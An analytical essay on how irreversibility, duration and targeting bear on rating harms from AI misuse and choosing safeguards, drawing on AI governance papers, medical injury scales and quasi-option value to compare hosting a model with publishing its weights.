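# Irreversibility in rating harms and choosing safeguards

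## What irreversibility, duration and targeting mean

A harm is irreversible when no available means can return the victim to their earlier state without unacceptable sacrifice. Irreversibility matters in ranking harms and choosing safeguards, particularly in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), where developers and regulators must decide how much legitimate use to give up to stop misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence.

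Three misuses of AI show the range from reversible to irreversible harm. In the first, a criminal has a language model write a convincing fake message from a victim's bank. The victim sends money, and the bank refunds it within the week. In the second, someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague and posts it, and strangers copy it from site to site. In the third, someone uses AI to help design a poison, makes it and kills a person with it.

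When Anderljung and Hazell wrote, criminals were already automating fraud, and people were already making pornographic fakes without their subjects' consent. The poisoning is hypothetical, but they describe a relevant experiment. In 2021 two researchers modified MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises toxic ones, so that it rewarded toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on an ordinary laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. These were predictions, and a poisoner would still have needed the ingredients and a way to spread the toxin.

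### Severity and its parts

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a report for the OECD, treats risk as a function of both probability and severity. Death by an AI-designed poison is therefore a very severe harm, but it can be a small risk if it is unlikely enough.

Two components of severity are uncontroversial. Magnitude is how intense a harm is at a given moment and how many people it affects. Duration is how long the harm lasts. The simplest way to combine them is to add up the magnitude over time. If m(t) is the magnitude at time t and the harm lasts from 0 to T, the total is the integral of m(t) from 0 to T. On an arbitrary scale, a harm of magnitude 2 that lasts three years then has the same total as a harm of magnitude 6 that lasts one. This sum has no separate term for irreversibility.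 An irreversible harm will often have a large T, and it is an open question whether irreversibility adds anything to severity beyond that.

Published frameworks define severity differently. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a method for assessing AI risks, equates it with the "magnitude or intensity" of negative impacts, though magnitude is only one part of severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes reversibility in its five-level severity scale, whose lowest level for environmental damage extends up to "minor, reversible damage". Perset and Aranda, drawing on an analysis of more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, list severity, reversibility and timeframe as separate dimensions of harm.

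The definition of a "serious AI incident" applies irreversibility unevenly. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", whereas harm to property need only be serious. On that wording, a serious but repairable power grid failure would not qualify under the infrastructure heading, however many people lost power.

### Why duration and irreversibility come apart

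Irreversibility and long duration can occur separately. It is easy to treat "irreversible" as a stronger word for "long-lasting" because death, the clearest irreversible harm, is also permanent.

| | Short-lived | Long-lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Money stolen by fraud and refunded within a week | Wrongful exclusion from benefits, corrected after years |
| **Irreversible** | A leaked secret that soon ceases to matter | A death from a weapon made with AI help |

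How long a harm lasts is separate from whether it can be reversed. Suppose a company's plan to buy a rival leaks three days before the announcement. The disclosure is irreversible because nobody can make the readers forget it, but it does little further damage once the company has made its announcement. Now suppose an agency wrongly removes a claimant from its rolls, and a tribunal restores the payments four years later, with arrears. This harm lasted far longer than the leak's but was reversible throughout. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026), whose HARM66+ taxonomy calls duration "durance", similarly notes that exclusion can prolong financial harm that is otherwise mostly recoverable.

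Under this definition, whether a harm is reversible depends only on the state the victim ends up in. The claimant never gets the four years back, but if lost time made a harm irreversible, every harm would be irreversible, including the theft of a wallet that the police return an hour later, and the term would not help tell harms apart. If the claimant lost a home or fell ill during those years, these are further harms, and each needs its own classification. A single misuse will often cause several harms, some reversible and some not.

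### Degrees of reversal, and compensation

Most harms fall somewhere between fully reversible and fully irreversible. Repairs vary in how much they cost, how long they take and how completely they undo the harm. The phrase "at an acceptable cost" sets a threshold on this scale, and people may reasonably disagree about where it lies.

The threshold also depends on the remedies available, since a better treatment can make a previously irreversible injury reversible. The EU AI Act accounts for this by referring to "the technical solutions available" in its test of reversibility, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less fine-grained. Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the code selects systemic risks partly by whether they are "difficult or impossible to reverse".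 Grouping difficult with impossible loses a distinction, although a victim is no better off when nobody will pay for a repair than when repair is impossible.

A finer vocabulary comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*. They classify what AI agents do to files, databases and messages, so their subject is mistakes by software and not misuse, but the classes carry over. Among actions that change anything at all, they separate the restorable, the compensable, the hard to recover and the irreversible. Exact restoration, on their account, has three requirements:

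- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the person responsible has the power to put that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

The last requirement explains why deleting a message does not undo a disclosure, and it also applies to the fake intimate image. The person who posted the image can take it down, and the site can erase its copy, but neither can change the fact that people have already seen it.

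Waghmare and Sufi also found that reversing an action can itself do damage. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in every test. Something similar happens outside computing when an employer reinstates a wrongly dismissed worker and has to let the replacement go. A reversal that is complete for the victim may harm someone else, and an assessment of the reversal should include that harm.

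Compensation is different from reversal. To reverse a harm is to give back what the victim lost; to compensate for it is to give something else that leaves the victim in an equivalent position. With stolen money the difference disappears for the victim, because one hundred-pound refund is as good as another. It does not disappear for everyone. A bank that refunds a customer out of its own funds has moved the loss to itself, and the thief still has the money. (Anderljung and Hazell see a benefit in such arrangements: American rules that limit a cardholder's liability for fraud give banks a reason to invest in security.)

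A court might award damages for the intimate image, but the picture stays in circulation and in memory, and it is doubtful that any sum makes up for that. Death can't be reversed, and the person who dies can't be compensated, because any payment goes to the survivors.

A harm is irremediable when neither restoration nor compensation puts the victim in an equivalent position. Every irremediable harm is irreversible, but some irreversible harms can be compensated. Someone who misses a concert because a hacker brought down the ticketing system cannot attend it later, but may feel that a payment fully makes up for it. Many writers do not distinguish the two ideas. Waghmare and Sufi classify consequences as irreversible if nobody can recall or compensate them, and Khan and Prithula hold that irreversibility removes the possibility of "repair or compensation". Courts have their own tests for when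 money is an adequate remedy.

### The harm, the decision and the safeguard

So far, irreversibility has described harms. Decisions and safeguards can also be irreversible, and people arguing about AI often shift between the three.

A decision is irrevocable when the person who took it cannot withdraw it, whether or not anyone can undo the harm it causes. The standard example is the publication of a model's weights, the files of numbers needed to run the model. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can cut off a user or shut down the service. Once strangers hold copies of the weights, the developer can do neither. Published weights also weaken any safeguard that comes with them. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

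An irrevocable decision need not lead to irreversible harm. A developer cannot take back the decision to publish a model, but if its only misuse were small frauds that banks refund, every resulting loss would be reversible. A revocable decision can still lead to irreversible harm, because withdrawing a hosted model does not undo a death it has already helped a poisoner cause.

A safeguard, like a harm, may be easy or hard to undo. A developer can loosen a filter overnight or publish a withheld model next year, but publishing a model is hard to undo. Withholding can therefore have what economists call quasi-option value, the gain from keeping a choice open when the chooser will learn more before having to make it. But a revocable safeguard can still have irreversible effects. If a withheld model would have helped researchers find a drug a year sooner, releasing it later does nothing for the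 patients who died in that year.

### Breadth and timing of safeguards

A targeted safeguard reduces misuse while leaving most legitimate use intact. A coarse safeguard blocks legitimate use along with misuse. Withholding a whole model is the clearest example. Anderljung and Hazell call this conflict the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a Targetedness Ratio to measure it. Their verbal definition inverts the ratio in their formula. The formula divides the proportional fall in harm from misuse by the proportional fall in the value of legitimate use, so a higher ratio is better.

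In an invented example, a filter that removes 60% of the harm from misuse and 5% of the value of legitimate use has a ratio of 12. Withholding the model removes all of both, if misusers have no substitute, and has a ratio of 1. The filter scores far higher but leaves 40% of the harm in place, while withholding leaves none. The harm that still occurs with a safeguard in place is its residual harm. The ratio does not distinguish between kinds of residual harm, although refunded frauds are tolerable in a way that deaths may not be.

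Timing is a separate matter from breadth. Prevention stops a harm before it occurs, while other measures limit or repair it afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse Chain in which a person acquires the necessary capabilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and others then respond. They argue that restrictions on capabilities tend to be blunter than later measures because whoever imposes them knows less. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the security professional who defends it, and the two look alike when they ask.

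This tendency has exceptions on both sides. A drug-discovery model that runs only on its owner's servers can refuse to output compounds above a set toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who work on antidotes. This safeguard is targeted and comes before the harm. Withholding the model from everyone also comes before the harm, but it is coarse. After a fake intimate image has begun to circulate, a platform can compare new uploads with a digital fingerprint of the picture and remove the copies, which affects almost nothing else. Blocking all searches for the victim's name would be a coarse response because it would also hide her own work.

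A safeguard's breadth is independent of its timing. The fact that nobody can repair a harm is a strong reason to act before it occurs. Irreversibility justifies a broad safeguard only if the available targeted ones would let too much of the harm through.

### The two questions

The first question is whether irreversibility makes a harm more severe, apart from its magnitude and duration. Suppose two people suffer the same hardship for the same ten years. An official could have relieved the first person's hardship at any time by reopening the file, but nothing could have relieved the second person's. The sum of magnitude over time is the same for both, so the second person suffered the worse harm only if irreversibility itself adds to severity.

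One view is that irreversibility is a separate dimension of severity, so an irreversible harm is worse than a reversible one even when everything else is equal. Another view is that irreversibility matters only because it adds to expected loss through longer duration, further consequences and lost quasi-option value, so giving it a separate weight would count the same loss twice. A third view is that the lack of a remedy is what matters, so harms deserve special treatment when neither restoration nor compensation would be adequate.

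The other question is whether irreversibility justifies coarse safeguards. An answer to the first question does not settle this one, because someone can think irreversible harms are uniquely bad and still think a narrow filter is the best defence against them. Advocates of targeted safeguards hold that irreversibility is a reason to aim precisely at the few misuses that cause such harm and to leave other use alone. Advocates of coarse safeguards hold that losing legitimate use is acceptable when it prevents even a small residual harm that cannot be repaired.

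## Irreversibility as a separate dimension of severity

Treating irreversibility as its own dimension of severity means giving each harm at least three scores, for magnitude, duration and irreversibility. A higher score on any of them makes the harm worse. The case for this approach starts from the two people who had the same ten years of hardship, when an official could have relieved only one of them. Khan and Prithula give a reason to think that the sum of magnitude over time leaves something out. They argue that a reversible harm allows for "moral recovery and accountability", because whoever caused it can still put it right. An irreversible harm removes that chance, whatever its magnitude or duration.

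Severity concerns only what happened to the victim. The person who could have been helped might have the stronger complaint, since the official did nothing, but that complaint is about the official's blame.

In practice, people can rate irreversibility separately from other features of a harm. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents (language models that act through tools such as email and file systems) respond to risk, using recorded tasks edited one feature at a time. The six features included harm intensity, scale, the chance to intercept an action before it takes effect, and reversibility. Reversibility meant how far anyone could restore the affected entity afterwards, and ranged from a deleted file that is still recoverable to confidential information exposed in public. A panel of language models kept an edit only when the reviewers agreed that the intended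 feature had changed and the rest had stayed stable. This suggests that an assessor can change reversibility while holding intensity and scale fixed. The study doesn't show whether the irreversible version is worse, because it measured how agents behave. Duration was not one of the six features, so some edits may also have lengthened the harm.

### The HARM66+ ranking

Khan and Prithula's HARM66+ taxonomy sorts 66 types of harm into eleven categories, five for harm to things outside the individual (ecosystems, infrastructure, companies, institutions) and six for harm to people. It ranks the categories by irreversibility, with 1 the most irreversible, and gives each a range of durations. Short-term harms (scored 1) are temporary with a high potential for recovery, medium-term harms (scored 2) last one to ten years and are "possibly reversible", and long-term harms (scored 3) are generational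 or permanent.

The rows of the paper's table follow the irreversibility rank, but the duration column and its notes appear to follow the order of the taxonomy. For example, the row for physical infrastructure has a note about data breaches and software patches, and the row for psychological harm has one about bailouts. Anyone who copied the rows as they stand would record a dam failure as short- to medium-term. The table below pairs each duration with the category its note describes.

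| Irreversibility rank | Category | Duration, realigned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environmental and ecological | Long |
| 2 | Physical infrastructure | Medium to long |
| 3 | Physical or medical | Short to long |
| 4 | Psychological and cognitive | Medium to long |
| 5 | Reputational or identity | Medium to long |
| 6 | Social, cultural and political | Medium to long |
| 7 | Digital and technological | Short to medium |
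| 8 | Political, legal or expressional | Short to long |
| 9 | Social or relational | Short to medium |
| 10 | Economic and corporate | Short to medium |
| 11 | Financial or occupational | Short to medium |

The ranking gives a sensible order for the three misuses described earlier. A poisoning would fall under physical or medical harm (3), a fake intimate image under reputational or identity harm (5), and a refunded fraud under financial harm (11).

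The ranking is much less convincing for other cases, because the categories are so broad. Physical or medical harm includes both a death and a cut that heals in a week, so the cut ranks above an intimate image that circulates for the rest of the victim's life. Physical infrastructure, which ranks second, has a different problem. Khan and Prithula describe this harm as partly reversible but say that loss of life can make it irreversible. Deaths, however, belong to the physical or medical category, which ranks one place lower. Without the deaths, a collapsed bridge is mostly just expensive to rebuild, and it is hard to see why that should rank above physical or medical harm.

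The ranks are also the two researchers' own judgements. They checked that their taxonomy covers the harms in more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents, which is some evidence that the list of categories is complete, but not that the order is right. Their coding scheme allows subdivision down to single incidents, so a finer ranking is possible and would avoid the problem of the cut and the death.

At the level of categories, the ranking can't show that irreversibility adds anything beyond duration, because the two mostly rise together. The six most irreversible categories all extend into the long term, and only one of the other five does. Part of this overlap comes from the definitions, since a duration scale whose lowest step requires "high recovery potential" already partly measures reversibility. An assessor who then adds a score for irreversibility may be counting the same loss twice.

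### The weight that ethical theories give it

Khan and Prithula also ask how much eleven ethical theories care about each attribute. Their answers, in condensed form, are these:

| Theory | Weight on irreversibility, and the reason | Weight on duration |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | High: the negative impact lasts | High |
| Environmental ethics | High: extinction and ecosystem collapse are permanent losses | High |
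| Rawlsian justice | High: nothing can offset such a loss to the least advantaged | High |
| Ethics of care | High: trust and relationships may never mend | High |
| Pragmatism | Considerable: it limits future options | Moderate |
| Existentialist ethics | Considerable: the act permanently defines the person who did it | Moderate |
| Social contract theory | Depends on context: rational agents would reject a system that permits it | Moderate |
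| Virtue ethics | Depends on context: causing it may show a lack of prudence | Moderate |
| Rights-based ethics | Minor: a violation is wrong even if someone remedies it | Moderate |
| Deontology | Minor: a wrong act stays wrong even if someone undoes the harm | Low |
| Natural law | Not decisive: acts are right or wrong by their purpose | Low |

Irreversibility carries great weight in ethical theories based on outcomes. Utilitarians add up well-being, and a harm that nobody can reverse goes on reducing the total. Environmental ethicists value species and ecosystems for their own sake, and no later effort brings back an extinct species. Deontologists ask whether an act breaches a duty, and rights theorists ask whether it violates a right. The answer to either question is settled once the person acts, even if the harm is later reversed, as when a thief returns the money.

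Khan and Prithula illustrate the difference with deforestation. A utilitarian might tolerate clearing a forest if it can regrow. A deontologist may oppose the clearing even then, as a breach of a duty of stewardship or of a duty to future people.

These weights are weaker evidence about severity than they look, because the low ones, from deontology and rights-based ethics, concern whether an act is wrong rather than how bad the resulting harm is. A deontologist can hold that theft and murder are both forbidden and still think murder does more damage, partly because it is irreversible.

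Several of the views that give irreversibility a high weight do so for other reasons. The utilitarian is concerned with how long the harm lasts. Extinction is both permanent and irreversible, so it can't separate duration from irreversibility. The pragmatist is concerned with the loss of options, the Rawlsian partly with the impossibility of compensation, and the existentialist with what the act does to the wrongdoer. The ethics of care comes closest to supporting a separate dimension, because it suggests that a ten-year estrangement that either side could have ended at any time may well differ in severity from a ten-year estrangement that neither could have ended.

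The theories also do not condemn the most irreversible categories of harm most directly. In a separate exercise, Khan and Prithula scored how directly each theory condemns each category. Environmental harm, which ranks first for irreversibility, averages 2.09 out of 3, while economic and corporate harm, which ranks tenth, averages 2.27. Physical or medical harm has the highest average, at 2.91.

### Three ways to combine the scores

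An assessor who has scored magnitude, duration and irreversibility still needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can matter more than the scores. Khan and Prithula write that the ethical score "rises sharply when harm is both long-lasting and irreversible", but they provide no formula.

In an invented example, magnitude runs from 1 to 10, and duration and irreversibility each run from 1 to 3. Harm A, an intense illness with a quick and full recovery, scores 9 for magnitude, 1 for duration and 1 for irreversibility. Harm B, a mild, untreatable impairment that lasts for life, scores 3 on all three.

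| Rule | Harm A | Harm B | Worse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | A |
| Multiply the scores | 9 × 1 × 1 = 9 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | B |
| Compare irreversibility first | 1 | 3 | B |

When the scores are added, the ranking of A and B depends on the weights. If duration and irreversibility each carry a weight w relative to magnitude, A totals 9 + 2w and B totals 3 + 6w, so B becomes the worse harm once w exceeds 1.5. Adding the raw scores sets w at 1 without justification. Magnitude also has a longer scale in this example, so it can change the total more.

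Multiplying the scores fits the remark about a sharp rise better than adding them. For a harm of magnitude 3, raising irreversibility from 1 to 3 increases the product by 6 points if the duration is 1 and by 18 if the duration is 3, but increases the sum by 2 in both cases. Multiplying also isolates the contribution of irreversibility. Magnitude times duration is 9 for both harms, so B is rated worse only because its irreversibility score triples its total. This makes an irreversible harm count as three times as bad as a fully reversible one that is otherwise identical, and a three-step scale gives no support for that figure.

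The ranking by product also depends on an arbitrary choice of codes. The codes 1, 2 and 3 express only an order, and 3, 4 and 5 would express the same order. With those codes for duration and irreversibility, A scores 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 and B scores 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, so A now ranks as the worse harm although neither harm has changed.

Comparing irreversibility first avoids this, because it uses only the order of the scores. Magnitude and duration then only break ties, so the leaked takeover plan would rank above the claimant's four years without benefits, which is an unattractive result. An assessor could limit the rule to harms above some minimum magnitude, but would then have to justify the minimum, and a harm just below it would abruptly lose its priority.

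The steps between ordinal severity codes can be very unequal. *Severity of injuries in different modes of transport* reports the average number of years lost to disability for each class of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, using Swedish injuries from 2007 to 2011. Years lost to disability combine how disabling an injury is with how long it lasts. The averages for classes 1 to 6 are 0.012, 0.107, 3.3, 9.8, 18.0 and 25.4 years. Moving from class 2 to class 3 multiplies the loss by about 31, while moving from class 5 to class 6 multiplies it by 1.4. Adding class numbers would treat these two steps as equal. Losses also vary widely within a class. In class 3 the median loss is 0.05 years and the average is 3.3, because most of these injuries cause little loss and a minority cause a great deal.

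### Injury scales that put permanence first

Two scales in medicine nearly follow the rule of comparing irreversibility first. American insurance regulators classify injuries in malpractice claims with nine codes. *SPS Distribution of Injury Severity in MedMal Cases*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, traces these codes to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In the version the Missouri Department of Insurance gives to those who report claims, codes 1 to 4 are for temporary injuries and codes 5 to 9 are for permanent ones, with death at 9. Within each group, the codes rise with the magnitude of the injury.

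Minor permanent injury (5) therefore ranks one step above major temporary injury (4). Code 5 covers permanent injuries that do not disable, and its examples include the loss of fingers or toes and minor organ damage. Code 4 includes burns, surgical material left in the body, and even brain damage if the doctors expect a full recovery. On this scale, losing a toe is more severe than brain damage that takes months to heal. The Missouri Department of Insurance also separates temporary from permanent injuries in the statistics of its 2021 liability report, which groups the codes as 1 to 4, 5 to 8, and 9.

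Japanese hospitals rank injuries in a similar order. *Patient safety incident reports related to traditional Japanese Kampo medicines* reproduces the National University Hospital Council of Japan's scale, which has one column for the continuity of an injury and another for its severity. A mild to moderate permanent injury (level 4a) ranks above a severe transient one (level 3b), even if the transient injury required surgery or a ventilator.

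Neither scale separates permanence from irreversibility. A lost toe is lost for life and nobody can restore it, so either fact could explain why it ranks above a temporary injury. Still, when the two medical systems had to rank injuries in a single order, both placed a small permanent injury above a much larger temporary one.

Malpractice payments only partly follow this order. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) covers payments in a US federal database for errors such as leaving an object inside a patient or operating on the wrong body part. For reports from 2004 to 2025, the median payment was $115,000 for a major temporary injury and $128,057 for a minor permanent one, in 2025 dollars. This matches the scale's order, but the gap is only 11% and the two distributions largely overlap. The middle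 half of payments ran from about $49,000 to $247,000 for the temporary injuries and from about $55,000 to $265,000 for the permanent ones.

The wider data may suggest the opposite. In *Medical Malpractice Payment Reporting (MMPR)*, a presentation for the same database, Lockett-Amaechi and Taylor (2025) chart median payments for all malpractice reports from 1990 to 2024. The categories appear to be in order of payment, and minor permanent injury is just below major temporary injury.

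Payments for death depart from the scale much more clearly. Bettis and colleagues found a median payment of $261,678 for death, against $337,644 for a significant permanent injury, a class that includes deafness and the loss of an eye. *Claims, liabilities, injures and compensation payments of medical malpractice litigation cases* reports a similar result from China, where median damages were $13,270 for death and $23,721 for serious injury. One likely reason is that survivors need years of care. Payments therefore don't measure severity, since hardly anyone believes that death is less severe than losing an eye.

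Payments are therefore a poor test of whether the scale has the right order. Bettis and colleagues say that comparisons of payments are descriptive of "the compensation environment rather than of injury severity". About 90% of the reports in their full dataset were settlements, whose amounts depend on bargaining and on the strength of the evidence. A better test of public judgement would have people choose between a severe injury that heals and a mild one that does not, and then vary duration and reversibility separately, which malpractice records can't do.

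### Keeping the dimensions apart

Some researchers prefer not to reduce severity to one score, partly because of the quality of the data. *AI Harmonics* cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuses, often rate the same incident's severity differently because they lack information. It concludes that ranks are safer than precise numbers, but it still places each harm on one ranked scale.

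*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the method to several scales at once, using a tool from the study of inequality. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that each share of the population holds, and a Gini index condenses the curve into one number. A Lorenz zonoid generalizes the curve to several quantities. In the paper's small worked example of five observations with two values each, the top two observations (40% of the data) hold 63% of the total on one measure and 59% on the other. The zonoid keeps both percentages so they can be compared, whereas a single score would merge them.

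They applied this to 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each incident has 30 ratings, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm across ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the most concentrated distributions.

This method is useful for studying irreversibility, but the data don't cover it. The ten types classify harms by what was harmed, and the ratings include neither duration nor reversibility. An analyst could replace the direct, indirect and inferred ratings with magnitude, duration and irreversibility, but someone would first have to rate the incidents on those attributes. A high concentration also means that the ratings are unequally distributed, not that they are high. Giudici and colleagues still end with an index that gives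 one number for each type of harm, so their method only delays combining the ratings into a single figure.

Chin's more practical reason for keeping dimensions apart is that different dimensions call for different responses. He describes catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and lists measures to match. For example, intentional misuse calls for identity checks on customers, and accidents call for an analysis of what failed. Reversibility is not one of his seven dimensions, although he cites two earlier lists that include it. The same reasoning would apply to it. Harm A, the intense illness with a full recovery, calls for emergency treatment, while harm B, the lifelong impairment, calls for prevention because treatment is no use. A planner who saw only the totals of 11 and 9 would not know that the harms need different responses. Khan and Prithula make the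 related claim that detailed harm profiles can replace "coarse, ad hoc controls".

Separate scores can still support some rankings. If one harm is at least as bad as another on every dimension and worse on at least one, it is the worse harm under any reasonable weights. Harms A and B can't be ranked this way, because A is worse on magnitude and B is worse on the other two dimensions, so a decision-maker has to say which dimensions matter more. The harms to the two people with ten years of the same hardship can be ranked. They tie on magnitude and duration, and the harm to the person whom nothing could have helped scores higher on irreversibility. This ranking holds only for someone who already accepts irreversibility as a dimension of severity.

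## Irreversibility as part of expected loss

Someone who rejects irreversibility as a separate dimension would say that the two people who endured the same hardship for ten years suffered equally, because the official never provided the relief available to one of them. On this view, an assessor who has counted a harm's duration, its further consequences and the choices that remain open has already counted irreversibility.

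The view can also explain why the second person's position seems worse, since it was worse at the outset. Suppose there was an even chance that the official would reopen the first person's file after one year, and otherwise it would stay closed. The first person then faced an expected 5.5 years of hardship and the second faced ten. Anyone who could protect only one of them at that point should have chosen the second. By the end of the tenth year, with the file still closed, both had lost the same amount.

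### Counting the loss once

Health statisticians measure loss in roughly this way with the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of full health. They multiply the intensity of a disability, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, by the years it lasts, and add the years people lose by dying early. A disability rated 0.2 that lasts ten years comes to 2 DALYs, and a death that takes away 40 expected years comes to 40. The measure has no term for irreversibility, but the death still counts as twenty times worse because the total includes every year the person lost.

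The same method works for a harm that someone can undo. Suppose the victims of a harm lose 100 a day, and the harm lasts 1,000 days if nobody can undo it, for a total loss of 100,000. If someone undoes it on day 10 at a cost of 2,000, the victims lose 1,000 and the total is 3,000. The total loss is about 33 times as large when nobody can undo the harm. The difference is the loss over the 990 extra days, minus the cost of the repair.

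If an assessor also multiplies the first total by 3 because the harm is irreversible, it becomes 300,000, or 100 times the total for the repaired harm. The added 200,000 doesn't represent any more days of suffering or any more victims. This is the double-counting argument. The harm lasts 1,000 days because it is irreversible, and the first total already includes all of those days.

Some victims despair because they know that they will never recover. A defender of the multiplier might cite this in its favor, but it is a reason to raise the magnitude instead. If despair adds 20 a day, the harm rises to 120 a day and 120,000 in total. This also gives the right result for victims who don't know that the harm is permanent, whereas a flat multiplier would count despair they don't feel.

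The argument does depend on a good measure of duration. HARM66+ puts generational and permanent harms on the same step of its duration scale, so a separate irreversibility rank may recover information the scale loses. An assessor with only three duration steps could reasonably keep the separate rank to correct for the crude scale.

### Losses that have no substitute

The best reply to the double-counting argument is that the sum assumes a common unit, and some losses don't have one. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, separates two ideas behind environmentalists' emphasis on irreversibility. The first, from economics, is that keeping options open has value. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some goods are qualitatively distinctive, so no amount of another good can replace them. He calls such goods incommensurable, and adds that this does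 not make them infinitely valuable. He thinks climate change fits the first idea best and the extinction of a species fits the second.

Neither idea is limited to the environment. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also applies the concept to medicine and public health, and the second idea would readily apply to misuse. When a child dies in a poisoning, no number of good days can make up for the parent's loss. An assessor who records that loss as 100 a day assumes that enough good days could offset it, and so leaves out what makes it terrible.

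Economists can answer that people do put a price on at least the risk of such losses. Many would pay to preserve a remote island they will never visit. Economists call this the island's existence value, and Sunstein notes that American federal courts have told agencies to count existence value when they assess damage to natural resources. This is only a partial answer, because the amount people would pay to make a loss less likely would not make up for the loss once it had happened.

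A second, stronger answer is that a multiplier needs a common scale just as much as a sum does. If 100,000 fails to measure the loss of a species, multiplying it by three won't help. The reply is therefore a good reason to report some losses separately from the total, but no reason to add an extra score for irreversibility.

Having no substitute is also different from being irreversible. A burned banknote is gone for good, but another note of the same value can replace it. A stolen painting may be unique, but the police can return it. The reply is about losing something unique for good, and the uniqueness accounts for much of how bad that loss is.

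### The value of keeping a choice open

The calculations so far assumed that the harm's duration was known. Decision-makers usually have to choose before they know how much harm will follow, and irreversibility then affects the choice in a second way. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea for land that a developer cannot restore after building on it. Claude Henry developed it in a paper the same year. All three concluded that the prospect of learning more about the land's value strengthens the case for leaving it alone for now.

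The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, simplifies the model to a forest and two periods. The return from farming the land is certain. The forest's value in the second period may turn out to be low, or it may be high, perhaps because the forest holds useful genetic information. The owner can wait to clear the forest but cannot bring it back after clearing it.

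In the chapter's illustration, an owner who keeps the forest for both periods gets 320 if its value is high and 60 if it is low. An owner who keeps it for one period and then clears it gets 140 in either case. If the owner learns the forest's value between the periods, they can keep it and get 320 if the value is high, or clear it and get 140 if the value is low. Committing to permanent preservation at the start would risk getting only 60, and clearing the forest at once would rule out the 320.

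Quasi-option value is the gain from this flexibility. The OECD defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of committing now to the better option. It depends on uncertainty and the chance to learn, and usually arises because one of the choices is irreversible. It does not require the decision-maker to dislike risk.

The double-counting argument also applies to quasi-option value, which is the difference between a good decision procedure and one that ignores the chance to learn. The OECD insists that it is not a further kind of value to add to a cost-benefit total, although it often appears in the literature as one. An analyst who has compared every plan, including those that wait for more information, has already found the best one, so there is nothing left to add.

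Estimates of the size of quasi-option value vary widely. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues measured how much less people would pay if they had to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more. The difference was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay, though the sample was only 158 people.

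### Hosting a model or publishing its weights

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding how to release a model. In an invented example with two periods, access through the developer's own servers yields benefits of 8 per period, and published weights yield 10 because users can adapt the model freely. With probability 0.2, the model has a capability that misusers will exploit, causing a loss of 60 in each period they have access. The developer doesn't know at the start whether the capability exists but finds out by the end of the first period. Published weights also make safeguards easier to remove, but the example uses the same loss per period for both kinds of release to isolate the effect of irreversibility.

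| Plan | Result if harmless (0.8) | Result if harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 20 | −100 | −4 |
| Host for both periods regardless | 16 | −104 | −8 |
| Host, and withdraw after bad news | 16 | −52 | 2.4 |
| Withhold for both periods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hosting with the power to withdraw is the best plan in the table. Compared with publication, the developer gives up 2 in benefits each period, or 4 in total. In return, the developer can stop the second period's harm, which avoids a net loss of 52 with probability 0.2 and so is worth 10.4 in expectation. The net advantage over publication is 6.4. The best plan that ignores the news is to withhold the model, which has a value of 0, so the quasi-option value under the OECD's definition is 2.4.

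Publication scores badly because nobody can stop the loss in the second period, and the −100 already includes that loss. Subtracting a further penalty for irreversibility would count that loss twice.

The advantage of being able to cut users off disappears if the developer learns nothing, for example because it cannot see what they do with the model. It can then host the model for both periods, which is worth −8, or withdraw it after the first, which is worth −4. The first plan is worse than publication and the second only equals it. If the developer instead detects a harmful capability with probability q and never raises a false alarm, hosting until it detects one is worth −8 + 10.4q. That beats publication when q is above about 0.38, and it beats withholding the model only when q is above about 0.77.

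Withdrawal also doesn't prevent the loss in the first period. If the capability exists, misusers cause a loss of 60 before anyone knows it does, and the result is still −52 even if the developer acts as quickly as the example allows.

### When learning favours caution

Expecting to learn more is not always a reason to hold back now, although the forest and the model might suggest it is. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. They call this independent learning.

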